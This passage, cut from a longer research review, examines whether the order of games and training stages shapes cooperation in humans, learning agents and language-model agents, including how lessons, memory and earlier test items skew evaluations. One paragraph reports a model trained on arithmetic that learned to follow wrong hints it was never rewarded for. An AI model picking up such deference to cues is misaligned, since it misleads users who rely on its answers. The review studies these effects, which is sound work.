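| 12 | At the start of the session | 80% | 97% |
| 13 | At the start of the session | 70% | 71% |
| 14 | At the start of the session | 80% | 85% |
| 11 | Again, at the end | 40% | 11% |
| 12 | Again, at the end | 80% | 99% |
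| 13 | Again, at the end | 80% | 80% |
| 14 | Again, at the end | 80% | 95% |

All seven openings at 80% led to lasting cooperation, and both openings at 40% led to defection. Of the three groups that opened at 70%, one collapsed and two did not. Mixed results are to be expected at 70%, because when seven people in a group of ten cooperate, six of the nine others each cooperator faces also cooperate. That is exactly two thirds, the share at which cooperating and playing safe yield the same payoff.

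The threshold works well, but this supports only one part of the model. Almost any theory in which people move towards the better-paying action would predict the same. The model does less well on its more distinctive claim, that the opening mixture comes from copying.

By the end of the first prisoner's dilemma, nearly everyone was defecting. If three quarters of the players had copied that behaviour into the stag hunt, about 25% would have cooperated in its first round. That is below both thresholds, so all seven groups that moved from the prisoner's dilemma to the stag hunt would have become stuck, but only group 9 did. In the other six, between 70% and 100% cooperated immediately, so at most 30% can have copied their earlier defection. A group can escape only if γ is below one half in the easier stag hunt and below one third in the harder one. Most of these groups evidently met that condition.

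Even group 9 is doubtful evidence of copying, because its members may have been less trusting to begin with. Only one of the ten cooperated in the first round of the session, before the group had any shared history, compared with four to seven in the other groups that began with a prisoner's dilemma.

Group 11 fits the model better. It had ended up playing safe in its first stag hunt, and when it played that game again after the prisoner's dilemma, four of its members cooperated at first. Eight did in groups 12, 13 and 14, which had also just spent a whole stage defecting but had cooperated in their first stag hunt. Players seem to have followed the precedent from the same game rather than the most recent one, as the rule of copying the closest game implies. But this is one group against three, and its members may have differed from the others from the start.

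### What the model assumes

Bednar and Page say they aim to uncover a core logic, not to derive testable predictions or fit history exactly. Several of their simplifying assumptions would matter a good deal in practice.

The outcome can also depend on how players measure the similarity between games. Suppose a population has played safe in game 7 and trusted in game 14, and now meets game 10. By subtraction, 10 is closer to 7, so the population plays safe and each player gets 6 points. By ratio, 10 is closer to 14, so everyone trusts and gets 10. The model doesn't specify which measure players would use. The choice may matter more when games differ in more than a single number, and they usually also differ in their labels, partners and number of players.

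The model also assumes that the same share of players copy from the closest precedent, however different that precedent is. Games 7 and 14 are nothing alike, for example, but three quarters of the model's players still copy from one to the other. Duffy and Fehr's data suggest that similarity matters. In their more similar pair of games, players who met more cooperation in the first two rounds of the session were somewhat more hopeful when the game changed. In the less similar pair, the link was too weak to distinguish from chance.

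People may not carry over trust and distrust equally either. An appendix to *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty* (2021) describes repeated games whose number of players changed halfway through the session. When groups shrank from four players to two, cooperation jumped immediately, so people did not carry over the lower cooperation of the larger groups. When groups grew from two to four, cooperation did not change immediately, so people did at first carry over the higher cooperation of the pairs. A single γ cannot describe both responses. By the end of the session, history reliably affected cooperation in pairs but not in groups of four. This resembles the distinction between susceptible and immune games, although the experiment was not designed to test it.

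It is unrealistic to assume that every player who ignores the past starts with the efficient action. Only 75% of the newcomers to the harder stag hunt in Duffy and Fehr's experiment did. If the same share of the players who ignore the past began the trust game by trusting, θ would have to exceed about 12.1, rather than 11.5, before trust could displace caution.

Learning is also less complete in real groups than in the model. In group 13's last stag hunt, eight people cooperated in every round and two defected in every round, although the two would have earned more by cooperating. The model has only two actions and an infinite population, so it cannot represent such stable minorities. It also leaves out intermediate steps, like the effort levels in a weak-link game, that might let a group escape a bad precedent gradually.

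With two colleagues, Bednar and Page ran the most direct test of the copying assumption, reported in *Directional behavioral spillover and cognitive load effects in multiple repeated games* (Liu et al., 2018). Each participant played one game with two partners for 100 rounds, then switched to a new game with one partner while continuing the old game with the other. When the two games were a prisoner's dilemma and a game that rewarded taking turns, participants applied strategies from the old game to the new one.

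Another of their results is harder to explain by simple copying. Some participants had a game in which the selfish action was best for everyone, either as their old game or as their new one. They reached the efficient outcome in the other games more often than the control groups did, although copying from such a game should have made them more selfish. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the lighter mental load of an easy game. Each person also had only one old game to copy from, so the experiment could not show whether people choose the most similar precedent when they have several.

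### Later versions of the idea

Bednar and Page have since built carry-over into models that do not use the copying rule. In *Institutions and Cultural Capacity* (2024; journal version 2025), the past affects which institutions a society chooses, not how people behave in a given one. The society assigns each new task to a market, a hierarchy or a democracy, whichever will perform best. Each type builds habits that help it work better, such as risk-taking in markets and rule-following in hierarchies.

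Here too, the order of tasks matters only when carry-over is strong enough, meaning that each type relies enough on its own habits. Suppose a type's performance is proportional to its share of existing institutions raised to the power β. A type with a 10% share then performs at about 90% of its potential if β is 0.05, but at only 10% if β is 1. When β is below one third, the three types end up with equal shares whatever came first. Above one third, one type comes to dominate, and at a β of one half it ends up with two thirds of all institutions. Early tasks largely decide which type dominates, because each choice shifts the shares a lot when there are few institutions and hardly at all when there are many.

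The second model replaces copying with a reward for consistency. In Bednar and Page's (2026) *Bootstrapping Sustainability Norms in Cultural–Institutional Coevolutionary Systems*, people play three stag hunts at the same time. In each game, both players get 4 if they both cooperate and 2 if they are both cautious. If only one cooperates, the cautious player gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Anyone who takes the same action in all three games also receives a bonus, α.

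Suppose people cooperate in one game and play safe in the other two. A player who switches to safe in that one game loses 1 point and gains the bonus, so the pattern breaks down once α exceeds 1. If people instead play safe in one game and cooperate in the other two, a player who switches to cooperation in that one game loses 2 points, so the pattern holds until α exceeds 2. As before, cooperation in a single game breaks down at a lower α than safe play in a single game.

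When α is above 2, only full cooperation and full caution remain stable. Bednar and Page also let cooperation in two of the games raise the reward for cooperating in the third. A large enough effect of this kind can spread cooperation to the third game without any bonus for consistency. But no combination of this effect and the bonus rules out universal caution, since a single player who starts cooperating in one game gains nothing from it and loses the bonus. Players in the 2018 model copy only their opening move and then learn, but here the bonus for consistency never fades, so further experience of the same games would not undo a cautious start.

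## Does the order of games change how language models play within a session?

In Bednar and Page's model, players begin a new game by copying what they did in an old one. A language model with fixed weights can carry over only what is in its prompt, whether as a transcript, a summary or notes from a memory file. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 show that such text can greatly change how a model plays. The evidence that the order of the games matters is much weaker. The most direct test found a difference between a planned sequence and a shuffled one, but the agents in the shuffled group may also have played fewer games before the final one.

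### A planned sequence and a shuffled one

Madmoun and Lahlou ran this test in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*. Each group had four agents, running on Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3, and played a ten-round public goods game. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and chose how many to contribute. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.6 and split it equally, so each contributed token returned 0.4 tokens to its giver. Agents could then punish each other, and every token spent on punishment took three from its target. Without punishment, each agent finishes with 200 tokens if nobody contributes and 320 if everyone contributes everything.

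Some groups went straight to this game. Others first played a short public goods game without punishment. A third set followed a planned sequence of a two-player prisoner's dilemma, a four-player one, the short public goods game and then the ten-round game. The last set played the same games in random order. After each game, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a lesson of two or three sentences for the agents' later prompts.

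| Before the ten-round game | Mean payoff | Standard deviation | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| No games | 211.7 | 22.7 | 30 |
| Short public goods game | 199.0 | 52.8 | 30 |
| Scrambled sequence | 182.0 | 39.8 | 30 |
| Planned sequence | 153.6 | 40.1 | 29 |

Agents with no earlier games earned the most, but they also differed from the others in which games they had played and how many lessons they had received, so only the comparison between the scrambled and planned sequences is relevant to order. The gap between those two is 28.4 tokens, with a standard error of √(39.8²/30 + 40.1²/29), or about 10.4, and a 95% confidence interval of about 8 to 49 tokens. This would be reasonable evidence of an order effect if the two sets of groups differed only in the order of their games.

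The scrambled trials also seem to have shuffled the ten-round game along with the others, though it was always fourth in the planned sequence. Madmoun and Lahlou don't list the scrambled orders, but their appendix quotes an agent playing that game as the third stage of a scrambled trial. Some agents would therefore have reached it after fewer games and with fewer lessons.

The number of earlier games could account for the whole gap between the scrambled agents and those that played the planned sequence, even if order has no effect. If the ten-round game was equally likely to come first, second, third or fourth, the scrambled agents played an average of 1.5 games before it, compared with three in the planned sequence. The average payoff fell from 211.7 tokens with no earlier games to 153.6 with three, a loss of about 19 tokens per game. If each earlier game lowers the payoff by the same amount,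 whatever the order, the scrambled agents should average about 183 tokens. They averaged 182. This explanation relies on a guess about the procedure, based on one label in an appendix. Repeating the experiment with the ten-round game always last would settle whether order has an effect.

Payoffs also varied between batches of trials. In a separate comparison, agents with no lessons and no communication averaged 184.4 tokens in what appears to be the same ten-round game, 27 fewer than the 211.7 in the table. This difference is nearly as large as the gap between the two sequences.

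Bednar and Page's model also gives a theoretical reason for doubt, because in it order matters only if players learn trust from some games and caution from others. Here, a selfish player had reason to defect in all three earlier games, because the number of rounds was fixed and known. None of the planned sequences began with a coordination game such as the stag hunt, and Madmoun and Lahlou acknowledge that starting with one might have produced a different result.

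### What the lessons taught

In one trial, all four agents cooperated at the start of the four-player prisoner's dilemma, and cooperation collapsed in the third and last round. Claude concluded that defecting from the first round was the dominant strategy. Yet under the rules in the agents' prompt, each agent scored 9 points in a round where all cooperated and 1 point in a round where all defected. The same log could have supported advice to cooperate until the last round. Claude was instructed to give concrete principles for future games without being told what the next one was, which may have encouraged it to generalise too far.

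When the ten-round game began, a DeepSeek agent cited these lessons and concluded that it should defect immediately to avoid being the only cooperator. Madmoun and Lahlou call this learned pessimism and found it in 62% of the reasoning they classified from the planned sequence.

To test whether the lessons were responsible, they repeated the planned sequence with generic advice instead, such as to consider the options carefully. The mean payoff rose from 153.6 to 251.1, and learned pessimism fell to under 5%. They conclude that the content of the lessons, not the sequence of games, caused the low payoff and the pessimism.

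Earlier games could affect later ones only through the lessons. The agents' weights did not change, and the prompts that Madmoun and Lahlou publish include the history of the current game but not of previous ones. An agent given generic lessons had played the earlier games but had no record of what happened in them. The experiment therefore cannot show whether a plain transcript would also have made agents pessimistic.

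Agents given generic lessons earned 39 tokens more than agents who went straight to the ten-round game, even though they had hardly any more information. Either a few sentences of vague advice help a great deal, or payoffs vary so much between batches that the other gaps in earnings are less certain than they look.

### Payoff is a poor measure of cooperation

Contributions fell fastest after the planned sequence, but agents also lowered payoffs by punishing each other. They ended with 153.6 tokens, less than the 200 they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished. Low contributions alone cannot explain that shortfall, so punishment must have reduced payoffs by an average of at least 46 tokens per agent.

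The cooperation rates that Madmoun and Lahlou report are not very informative. The rate is 0.0% for both the original lessons and the generic ones, even though the agents with generic lessons must have contributed at least 8.5 of their 20 tokens per round to average 251.1 tokens.

Another of their experiments shows that payoffs can be a misleading measure of cooperation. When each agent could send the others one word before contributing, average contributions rose from 48% to 71% of the maximum, but the mean payoff fell from 184.4 to 127.5. Without punishment, those contributions would have produced mean payoffs of about 258 and 285, so punishment lowered the mean payoff by about 73 tokens without communication and 158 with it.

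One-word messages worked far better in a four-player stag hunt. Each agent got 10 points if all four hunted the stag, while an agent that hunted a hare got 3 whatever the others did. If the agents choose independently, hunting the stag is worthwhile only for an agent that is at least 67% confident that each of the other three will hunt it too. Without messages, groups of four different models cooperated 0% of the time, and groups of two pairs from the same model families cooperated 52% of the time. With messages, usually the word "stag", these figures rose to 97% and 100%.

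So when a player's best move depends on what it expects the others to do, a one-word message can lead models with no history of cooperating to cooperate. Madmoun and Lahlou did not test whether such a message could also overcome learned pessimism. In a public goods game with a multiplier of 4, models contributed everything after one-word messages, but each player in that game gets back every token it contributes, so it loses nothing by contributing.

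### The same prices in different orders

In *When Machines Meet Each Other*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) had fifty GPT-5 agents decide whether to join an activity at a given price. Each agent gained more from joining if others joined too, so before deciding, it predicted how many would join. The agents all faced the same six prices, and the study changed only the order, which was rising, falling, or one of two zigzags.

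When agents gained a lot from each other's participation and could see the longest history, their predictions missed the equilibrium number of participants by about 5 in the rising and falling price orders, and by 9 and 14 in the zigzag orders. The order also affected the direction of the errors. Agents that started with high prices, when few should join, kept underestimating participation as prices fell, while agents that started with low prices came closer to the equilibrium. The first group resembles the population in Bednar and Page's model that learned caution in its first game and stayed cautious in games where trust would have worked better.

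However, Yu Liu and colleagues report 7,800 predictions from 26 conditions, each with six prices and fifty agents, which implies one run per condition. All the agents in a run saw the same public results, so each order provides only one observation per condition. The different orders also didn't end with the same game, so the experiment shows that order affected the agents' expectations along the way, but it doesn't show that order left them with different dispositions.

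### How much of the past a model sees

A defection can influence later play through the prompt only while the prompt still contains some record of it. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) varied how long that record lasted. They had seven open models play four social dilemmas for up to 500 rounds and showed them between 0 and 80 of the most recent rounds. One model, GPT-OSS-20B, cooperated in 92% of its prisoner's dilemma choices when it could see two rounds, but only 21% when it could see 80. A defection that stays visible for 80 rounds instead of two can provoke retaliation for much longer, and each retaliation adds another defection to the record.

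Jiayuan Liu and colleagues found this decline in 18 of 28 combinations of model and game. In the other ten, cooperation stayed at 95% or more however many rounds the model could see. Some of the declines were slight. In the trust game, for example, Mistral-7B's cooperation fell only from 38% with two visible rounds to 35% with eighty.

To separate the effect of the record's content from that of its length, the experimenters kept 80 rounds in the prompt but replaced 78 of them with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation in the trust game rose substantially in all five models they tested. Because the experimenters wrote the history themselves, this is strong evidence that a model's play depends on the history in its prompt. But they changed how much cooperation that history contained, so the result is closer to a mix effect than to an order effect, which they could have tested by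 rearranging the same 80 rounds.

Written reasoning often made the decline worse. In the game where reasoning reduced its cooperation most, Llama-3.3-70B always cooperated when it answered directly with eighty rounds in its context, but only 7% of the time when it wrote out its reasoning first. The models often used their reasoning to list past defections.

*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) found that in repeated play, models' choices depended more on their own previous move than on their partner's. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) found that other kinds of behaviour also tend to persist through a conversation, and that the latest turn has the most influence while earlier ones have some. If games work the same way, the last game before a test should affect play in the test more than the first game does. But a model may also repeat itself because its situation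 has not changed, so persistence alone does not show that it is copying its past moves.

### New partners

If past games have changed a model's disposition and not just its view of one partner, its first move against a stranger should reflect the change. *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (Tonini and Galke, 2025) measured such first moves in prisoner's dilemma tournaments. The agents revised a written plan every five rounds and kept it from one match to the next. The prompt hid each new opponent's identity in the first round and called the actions "a" and "b", so neither a familiar name nor the word "cooperate" could influence the choice.

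Two of the three models cooperated most with strangers when the tournament combined repeated play within teams and competition between them. This may not be due to experience, because the prompts also gave agents different goals. Some agents were told to maximise their own score, some their team's score, and those in the combined tournament both. Tonini and Galke did not vary the order of matches as a treatment, but their measure would suit an experiment that did.

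Models may also respond to new partners differently from people, so human findings about strangers may not apply to them. Gao and Raffo (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, compared five small open models with people in an earlier experiment. People cooperated 56% of the time with a fixed partner and 29% when partners kept changing. Three of the models cooperated at least 87% of the time in both conditions, and the other two cooperated more when partners changed. However, the models' changing partners had no memory, while their fixed partners did, so the two conditions differed in more than whether the partner changed.

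Some evidence suggests that models adjust quickly when a partner's behaviour changes. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani, 2025) tested this with opponents who switched strategy midway through a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The best model took 3.7 rounds to adjust, compared with 5.4 for people. But only ten people took part, and Singh and colleagues elsewhere describe the models as slower than humans, so the result deserves little weight.

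### Test games that influence each other

Suppose an evaluator measures a model's disposition by giving it twenty test games in one conversation. By the tenth game, the prompt contains a record of the first nine. The earlier games therefore act as a curriculum for the later ones, and a different order could produce a different score.

*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) measured this kind of contamination in yes-or-no judgments. Twelve models judged computer code, online comments and meals, either in a fresh conversation or after 5 to 50 earlier judgments, most of which had the same answer. The earlier judgments shifted the chance of a "no" by about five percentage points on average.

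The direction of this shift is less clear than its size. Temkit describes it as a pull towards the most common earlier answer, but the average score is negative, which by the paper's formula means a shift away from that answer. The effect also nearly disappears under the least favourable assumption about the roughly 7% of responses that could not be classified.

Five earlier one-sided judgments had as much effect as fifty, so even a short test may still be affected. The effect was the same whether those judgments came early or late in the conversation. The order of a test's items would still matter because it determines which items come before any given one. The shift was about twice as large for items the model was initially uncertain about.

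This last result is a particular problem for tests of disposition, because the most revealing games are those in which a model could plausibly make either choice. In Duffy and Fehr's harder stag hunt, a model should cooperate only if it is more than two-thirds confident that its partner will cooperate. If earlier test games lowered its confidence from 70% to 65%, it should switch to the safe choice. This example only illustrates how a small shift could reverse a choice, since Temkit measured verdicts, not confidence in partners.

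*Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) found that a model's earlier answers influence its later ones, and that the resulting order effects can differ between models, releases and system prompts (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation). Two versions of a model might therefore score differently because earlier test items affect one more than the other, even if both would play each game the same way in a fresh conversation.

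*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) tested how models' own earlier replies influence them by replacing those replies with neutral text. Of 595 failed attempts at multi-turn tasks, 303 succeeded after the replacement, while 195 of 1,329 successful attempts failed. Some of these results might have changed on any second attempt, but the overall success rate rose from 69% to 75%. In a smaller set of attempts, neutral text of the original length had almost the same effect, so the improvement did not come simply from shortening the prompt.

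Putting all the questions into a single prompt can cause problems too. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, gave models 25 decisions about dividing a budget, either all at once or one at a time. Two small models made less consistent choices when given all the decisions at once, while GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 did about equally well both ways. Asking one question at a time did not isolate the decisions, because earlier questions and answers stayed in the conversation.

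Temkit recommends a fresh conversation for every item. If that is too expensive, mixing items with different expected answers should help, though even balanced histories made models somewhat more likely to say no.

### Notes that outlast the conversation

Starting a fresh conversation is not enough to remove the effect of order if the agent keeps notes in an external memory. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, tested agents that wrote down lessons after each web-browsing task and consulted them in later ones. On one set of 812 tasks, agents without memory succeeded 54.8% of the time. Agents with one kind of memory succeeded 56.3% of the time in the usual order, which runs roughly from easy to hard, but 49.8% in a shuffled order. The small gain in the usual order could easily be due to chance.

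These results measure success at tasks, not cooperation, but notes from one task guided the next much as Claude's lessons did in Madmoun and Lahlou's experiment. The notes also went wrong in a similar way. For example, agents advised themselves to use programming interfaces when they could only use a browser. When Ye and colleagues gave the agents better information about the tasks and the environment as they wrote their notes, the losses in the shuffled orders shrank by 31%.

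Memory also made results less repeatable. Across two memory methods and twelve groups of tasks, repeated runs in the same order varied more with memory than without it in 17 of 24 comparisons. Each order needs several runs because a chance event in an early task can change the notes and so affect every later task.

*Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) used a design better suited to testing disposition. Agents learned from the same five tasks in the original order, in reverse or in a third order, and then attempted the same new tasks. A different learning method performed best for each order. But some memory systems may be less sensitive to order. In *Evo-Memory* (2025), an agent that kept revising its notes performed well whether the tasks went from easy to hard or from hard to easy.

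Comparing orders fairly also requires clearing the agent's memory between them. *EASE* (2026) ran the same 120 household tasks in six orders and started each order with an empty memory. Researchers running a battery of test games need to clear the memory before every game. Otherwise, an agent that meets a defector in the first game could write down that partners defect and read that note at the start of the second game, even in a new conversation.

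## Does training order leave a lasting disposition in a model's weights?

Training changes an agent's weights, and those changes remain when its memory is cleared. In small agents trained from scratch, early training can determine which equilibrium they settle on later. In language models, a tendency learned in one environment can appear in very different ones. But none of the experiments below compared opposite orders of the same games, so they provide little evidence about the effect of order itself.

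### A hunting game in two stages

In *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma* (2024), Yasir, Howes and colleagues placed two learning agents on a five-by-five grid with a stag and two plants. If the agents reached the stag together, each gained 25 points. An agent that reached it alone lost 1 point, and one that reached a plant gained 2. Each agent adjusted its policy to earn more points and treated the other agent as part of the environment.

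In three versions of the game, all with a stag that moved at random, the agents almost always learned to forage. Their combined score rarely exceeded 4 points per episode, though they could have earned 50 by hunting the stag together. Yasir and colleagues extended training from 1,000 rounds of learning to 12,000 and tried many different settings, but neither change improved the result.

Training then ran for 1,000 rounds in two stages. In the first stage, plants were worth nothing and every time step subtracted half a point, so the agents could gain points only by hunting together. The second stage restored the original rewards, so foraging earned points again. After 500 rounds of the second stage, or two million time steps, the agents still hunted together often enough to score far more than foragers.

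Yasir and colleagues also paired agents with these two histories. The table gives the average rewards in one version of the game, with the row agent's reward first.

| | Other trained in two stages | Other trained directly |
|---|---|---|
| Trained in two stages | 10.76, 10.81 | 0.45, 1.89 |
| Trained directly | 1.95, 0.59 | 1.93, 1.89 |

If these two policies are the only options, the game has two equilibria. An agent whose partner hunts would drop from about 10.8 points to 2 if it switched to foraging, and an agent whose partner forages would drop from about 1.9 to 0.5 if it switched to hunting. So both kinds of agent are doing the best they can with a partner like themselves, and their training determined which equilibrium they reached.

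Yasir and colleagues call foraging the risk-dominant equilibrium, but by the usual definition hunting is risk dominant here. An agent whose partner is equally likely to hunt or forage would average 5.6 points from hunting and 1.9 from foraging. Hunting is worthwhile if the partner is more than about 14% likely to hunt, so caution about the partner poorly explains why the directly trained agents foraged.

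A more likely explanation is that untrained agents seldom land on a moving stag at the same moment, while plants stay still. The agents may therefore have learned to forage before they discovered how much hunting together earned. If so, the first stage taught them how to catch a moving stag with a partner rather than making them more willing to trust. Even the agents trained in two stages averaged about 11 points instead of 25, so they still often failed to hunt together.

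The agents trained in two stages had played a game that the others never played, so the difference between the two groups is a mix effect. To test for an order effect, a third group would have to play the same two stages in reverse. That group would finish in the game that rewards only hunting, so it might well end up hunting too.

Other features of a learner also affect which equilibrium it reaches. *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (2017) notes that independent learners settle on the safe choice when the payoff for hunting a stag alone is low enough. In *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026), agents with low risk aversion learned to hunt stags together, while highly risk-averse agents learned to take hares. Two agents with the same training history could therefore learn different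 strategies if their learning rules differ.

### Starting out selfish or starting out alone

*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) provides a comparison closer to an order effect. In one of its games, seven agents pick apples. Apples regrow faster when more are left in a patch, and never regrow once a patch is empty. The agents first trained alone, and the experimenters then added players one at a time.

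Groups of two to four players kept their harvests high in all five training runs, while groups of five to seven stripped the apple patches and everyone did worse. An agent gets the whole benefit of the apple it picks but bears only a share of the damage, and that share shrinks as the group grows. Agents that had learned restraint in small groups did not keep it when larger groups changed their incentives.

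Willis and colleagues then made these selfish agents share their rewards. Each agent kept a fraction *s* of its own reward and divided the rest equally among the other six. The experimenters lowered *s* in steps. When *s* was 0.33, the group still collected 295 apples on average, but at 0.29 it collected 540.

Another set of agents had previously trained only alone. They learned to cooperate even when they kept a slightly larger share of their rewards than the selfish agents' threshold, though more slowly than at lower shares. The same was true in a second game, about cleaning a polluted river. Earlier selfish training therefore seems to have made cooperation harder to learn. But the selfish agents had also trained for longer and under several different reward rules, so the two sets of agents differed in the amount and content of their training as well as its order.

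A third game shows how early experience can help agents find a strategy they would otherwise miss. Eating a red mushroom earns an agent 1 point, while eating a green one produces 2 points, divided equally among all players. Eating either colour makes more of that colour grow. An agent playing alone gets the full 2 points for a green mushroom, but with five players its share is only 0.4.

Agents that trained in a group of five from the beginning ate red mushrooms almost exclusively, while agents that trained alone and then in gradually larger groups ate more green ones. According to Willis and colleagues, green mushrooms are the better choice even for a selfish agent in a group of five, because the others will later eat and share the extra ones that grow. That benefit arrives so late that agents trained directly in the full group never learn to value it. As in the hunting game, early training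 seems to have helped agents discover a better strategy, which is different from making them more trusting.

Experimenters can also use early training to instil a particular belief. In *Accumulating Risk Capital Through Investing in Cooperation* (2021), agents first trained against opponents whose rewards encouraged them to return cooperation, then moved to the ordinary prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt, where nothing guaranteed that partners would do so. Here too, the agents trained in only one order.

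### Early experience against recent experience

Reinforcement learners can give too much weight to their earliest experience, a tendency known as primacy bias. An agent that trains repeatedly on its first few games may fit them so closely that later games hardly change it. In a related problem, loss of plasticity, a neural network becomes less able to learn anything new as training continues. Both problems give the first games in a curriculum more influence.

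However, an agent can lose its old behaviour when it trains on a new game, because training adjusts many of the same weights that stored what it learned in the old one. Willis and colleagues lowered the share of reward that agents kept, and they did so in small steps partly to limit this forgetting.

A simple learner illustrates both effects. Suppose an agent estimates how likely its partners are to cooperate, starting at 50%. After each round, it moves its estimate a fraction α of the way towards 100% if its partner cooperated, or towards 0% if its partner defected. It plays 100 rounds with partners who always cooperate and 100 with partners who always defect. The table shows its final estimate.

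| How the agent learns | Cooperators first | Defectors first |
|---|---|---|
| α stays at 0.02 | 12% | 88% |
| Every round counts equally | 50% | 50% |
| α falls from 0.02 to 0.002 after 100 rounds | 76% | 24% |

In the harder of Duffy and Fehr's stag hunts, which has a two-thirds threshold, an agent whose learning rate α stays constant will cooperate only if it met the cooperators last. If α falls, the agent will cooperate only if it met them first. The same curriculum therefore produces opposite dispositions in the two agents. A developer who wants a trusting agent would need to know how quickly the agent's ability to learn declines.

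The experiments with small agents don't show which effect is stronger. Agents kept hunting in the second stage of the hunting game, but hunting still earned more reward than foraging, and that reward may have sustained the behavior. Agents in the larger apple-picking groups stopped showing restraint, but their incentives had changed, so they were at least partly learning something new, not just forgetting.

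Another of Yasir and colleagues' tests, in which a single policy controlled both agents, gives a hint of primacy. Different training runs produced very different strategies, even in a version with fixed starting positions and a fixed rule for the stag's movement. Yasir and colleagues suggest that chance events early in a run may have had too much influence. If so, two copies of an agent could develop different dispositions from the same games in the same order.

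### How rewards change traits they do not target

A language model already has many tendencies when it begins reinforcement learning, because it has learned from a huge amount of text. Reinforcement learning then makes some of its responses more likely and others less likely. A trait that happens to be common in the rewarded responses can become more common even if the reward doesn't depend on it.

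*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) uses an equation from evolutionary biology to describe how an update changes the average level of a trait in a model's responses. The change equals the covariance of *s*, a response's score for the trait, and ω, the response's probability after the update divided by its probability before. The covariance is positive when responses with more of the trait become more likely. For example, if a model cooperates in 40% of its responses and an update makes each cooperative response 1.2 times as likely, the cooperation rate rises to 48% and the covariance is 0.08.

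One test of the equation used a small language model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each question came with a hint about what someone else had answered, and the model earned a reward only for the correct answer. When the hints were right at least half the time in training, the model followed almost every wrong hint in the test. The experiment varied the accuracy of the hints, not the order of the questions, so it shows an effect of the training mix.

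The equation also suggests that order could matter, because a reward cannot strengthen a trait that never appears in the model's responses. Suppose an early game reduces cooperation to one response in a thousand, and the next game rewards it. A batch of 128 responses, the number Soubki and colleagues used per update, would have only a 12% chance of including any cooperative response to reinforce. If the rewarding game had come first, cooperation might have been common enough to persist. Soubki and colleagues did not test this, but the directly trained agents in the hunting game may have had the same problem.

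### Training language models on games

Fine-tuning on one game can change a language model's behaviour in others. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of GPT-4o on a prisoner's dilemma in which the second player sees the first player's move before choosing. Each version learned from 400 worked examples with different payoffs. In the "rational" version's examples, the player always maximised its own expected payoff. In the "moral" version's examples, the player gave half the weight to that payoff and half to what it would earn if its partner followed the same strategy.

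How often the moral version cooperated depended on the payoffs. When the gains from defecting were small, it cooperated more than 90% of the time. But in one game, it cooperated with a cooperative first mover just 32% of the time. In that game, a player who defected on a cooperator earned 90 and left the cooperator with 10, while mutual cooperation earned 55 each. If both players cooperated when moving first and defected when moving second, each would average 50, nearly as much as from mutual cooperation, so the moral rule gives only a weak reason not to defect.

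In the trust game, which was not in the training examples, the moral version handed over the money 99% of the time and returned some of it 88% of the time. The ultimatum game results fit the theory less well. According to Lu and colleagues, a player following the moral rule would propose an unequal split and accept any offer, but the moral version always proposed an equal split and accepted offers only 49% of the time.

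Lu and colleagues then had the models set prices as two competing firms. When the prompt emphasised competition, the rational version charged the equilibrium price and the moral version charged much less. The lower price is odd, because a firm that considers what it would earn if its rival charged the same price should prefer a higher one. The moral version may have learned a general idea of fairness, perhaps including fairness to customers, rather than the exact rule behind its training examples.

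Prompting alone worked less well than fine-tuning. When Lu and colleagues told the original GPT-4o in a prompt that it was selfish or moral, it cooperated often in both cases and responded little to the payoffs. Their comparison of the two fine-tuned versions is good evidence that training can put different strategic tendencies into a model's weights. But both versions were trained on the same single game and differed only in their objective, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of the mix or order of games.

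The choice of training game can matter too. *Pedagogical Games* reports that training a model with moral rewards on numerical games reduced its harmful actions by up to 35% in unrelated environments. This happened only with repeated public goods games, not with games of reciprocity between pairs, and only when the games' difficulty suited the model's ability. This is an effect of the training mix rather than its order, and it suggests that what carries over may depend on more than whether the model learned to cooperate.

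Cooperation learned in one game can also withstand a prompt that encourages exploitation. *You Only Align Once* (2026) trained the model Qwen3-14B only on the Red-Black Game, a team version of the prisoner's dilemma. It then placed 100 trained agents in Sugarscape, a simulated world where agents compete for resources and trade, and 100 untrained agents in a separate copy. All the agents received the same prompt to exploit others, but the two populations behaved very differently. Only their weights differed, so the training must have caused the difference.

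The same researchers found that one trained agent could influence others. In one scenario, adding it to a group of unmodified Llama agents raised cooperation from 62% to 90%. An agent can therefore show some of the effects of training that only its partner received. This complicates experiments on training order, because an agent's later behaviour may reflect its partners' training as well as its own. The researchers varied whether agents were trained and who their partners were, but not the order of their training.

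By contrast, researchers who train models on purely competitive games have not always measured cooperation. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models against copies of themselves on noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and a negotiation game. All three were zero-sum, so one player's gain was the other's loss. The main results concern reasoning. One model's average score on eight tests rose from 34.0% to 44.5% after training on all three games, and to 43.4% after training on poker alone.

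A model trained this way might learn to see every partner as a rival, or it might learn only to reason more carefully. Testing it on a stag hunt before and after training would help distinguish these possibilities, but Bo Liu and colleagues tested their models on reasoning problems and other competitive games. They mention cooperative games as a possible next step. Their experiment varied the mix of games by comparing training on one game with training on three. The program picked randomly among the three games, so the study did not compare planned orders.

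### Successive stages of ordinary training

Developers usually train a language model first to predict text, then to imitate examples of good answers, and then on preferences or rewards. *Coopshift* tested models from seven families on social dilemmas after each stage. The table shows how often they cooperated when they could see up to forty past rounds, first with the payoffs most favourable to cooperation and then with the least favourable.

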